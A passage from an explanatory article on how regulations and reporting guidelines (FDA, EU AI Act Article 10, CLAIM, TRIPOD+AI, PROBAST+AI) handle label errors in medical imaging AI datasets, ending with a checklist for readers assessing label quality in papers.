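Companies that sell medical software also answer to regulators. In the United States, the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Its section on device labelling, meaning the information supplied to users, recommends stating the criteria and expertise used to establish the reference standard for both the development and performance data. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals, results for important subgroups such as sex, age, race and disease severity, and known limitations. It does not recommend reporting a noise rate. In China, the standard YY/T 1833 sets out 17 quality characteristics for datasets used for AI devices. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as mandatory for registration.

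Article 10 of the EU AI Act deals with errors in training data most directly. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers must use suitable data management practices, including annotation, labelling and cleaning. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article sets no acceptable noise rate or method of measuring one, so a documented audit is a sensible way to support a claim of compliance.

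The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check which date is in force.

| Document | Who labelled the data | Reader agreement | Errors in training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Number, qualifications, instructions | Methods, but no required figure | Only through differences between training and test annotations |
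| TRIPOD+AI | Qualifications and demographics, if judgement is involved | Not covered | Only under general quality checking |
| PROBAST+AI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered by any of the 34 questions |
| FDA draft, labelling section | Criteria and expertise | Not covered | Only as a known limitation |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Annotation practices | Not mentioned | Must be as few as possible |

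None of the documents in the table includes an instruction to publish an estimated noise rate for the training labels. Two sentences are enough to report one, and the imagined team could write: "Two radiologists re-read 600 randomly chosen training films, and a third settled disagreements. We estimate that 6.5% of the report-derived labels were wrong (95% interval 5% to 8%), including 36% of the pneumonia labels."

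### A checklist for readers

A claim to have followed a reporting guideline is weak evidence that a paper's labels are good. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers that cited CLAIM. Only 12 supplied a completed checklist, and 70 merely mentioned some kind of adherence. The reviewers checked the claims item by item and found that 81% were valid on average. Readers therefore have to look for the label information themselves.

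| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What does the label record? | A written definition with borderline examples | A bare disease name, or a billing code used as a diagnosis |
| Where did the test labels come from? | CT, biopsy, follow-up or several blinded readers | The same software that labelled the training data |
| Did everyone have the same chance of a stronger test? | Follow-up for patients who had no scan or biopsy | Only patients whom doctors chose to scan |
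| How well did the readers agree? | A figure for each finding, with counts, before any discussion | "Consensus of two experts" and no figure |
| How many training labels are wrong? | A random re-read, with error rates for each class | A flagged list with no check of the unflagged cases |
| How did the team treat uncertain labels? | Results under more than one treatment | Uncertain cases silently dropped |
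| Is the test set large enough for the rare class? | A count of positive cases and an interval | Overall accuracy alone |
| Did the noise-handling method beat a fair baseline? | A pretrained network with early stopping, and repeated runs | One run, or a baseline trained until it memorised the errors |
| If the team added errors, were they realistic? | Case-dependent errors at several rates, with a constant share of positives | Random flips at one rate |
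| Could the labels be worse for some patients? | Label checks and results for each group | Subgroup results against unchecked labels |

No study will do well on every row, and which rows matter most depends on what the paper claims. The source of the test labels matters most when a paper reports a model's accuracy, while the baseline and the number of runs matter more when it claims that a new training method works.
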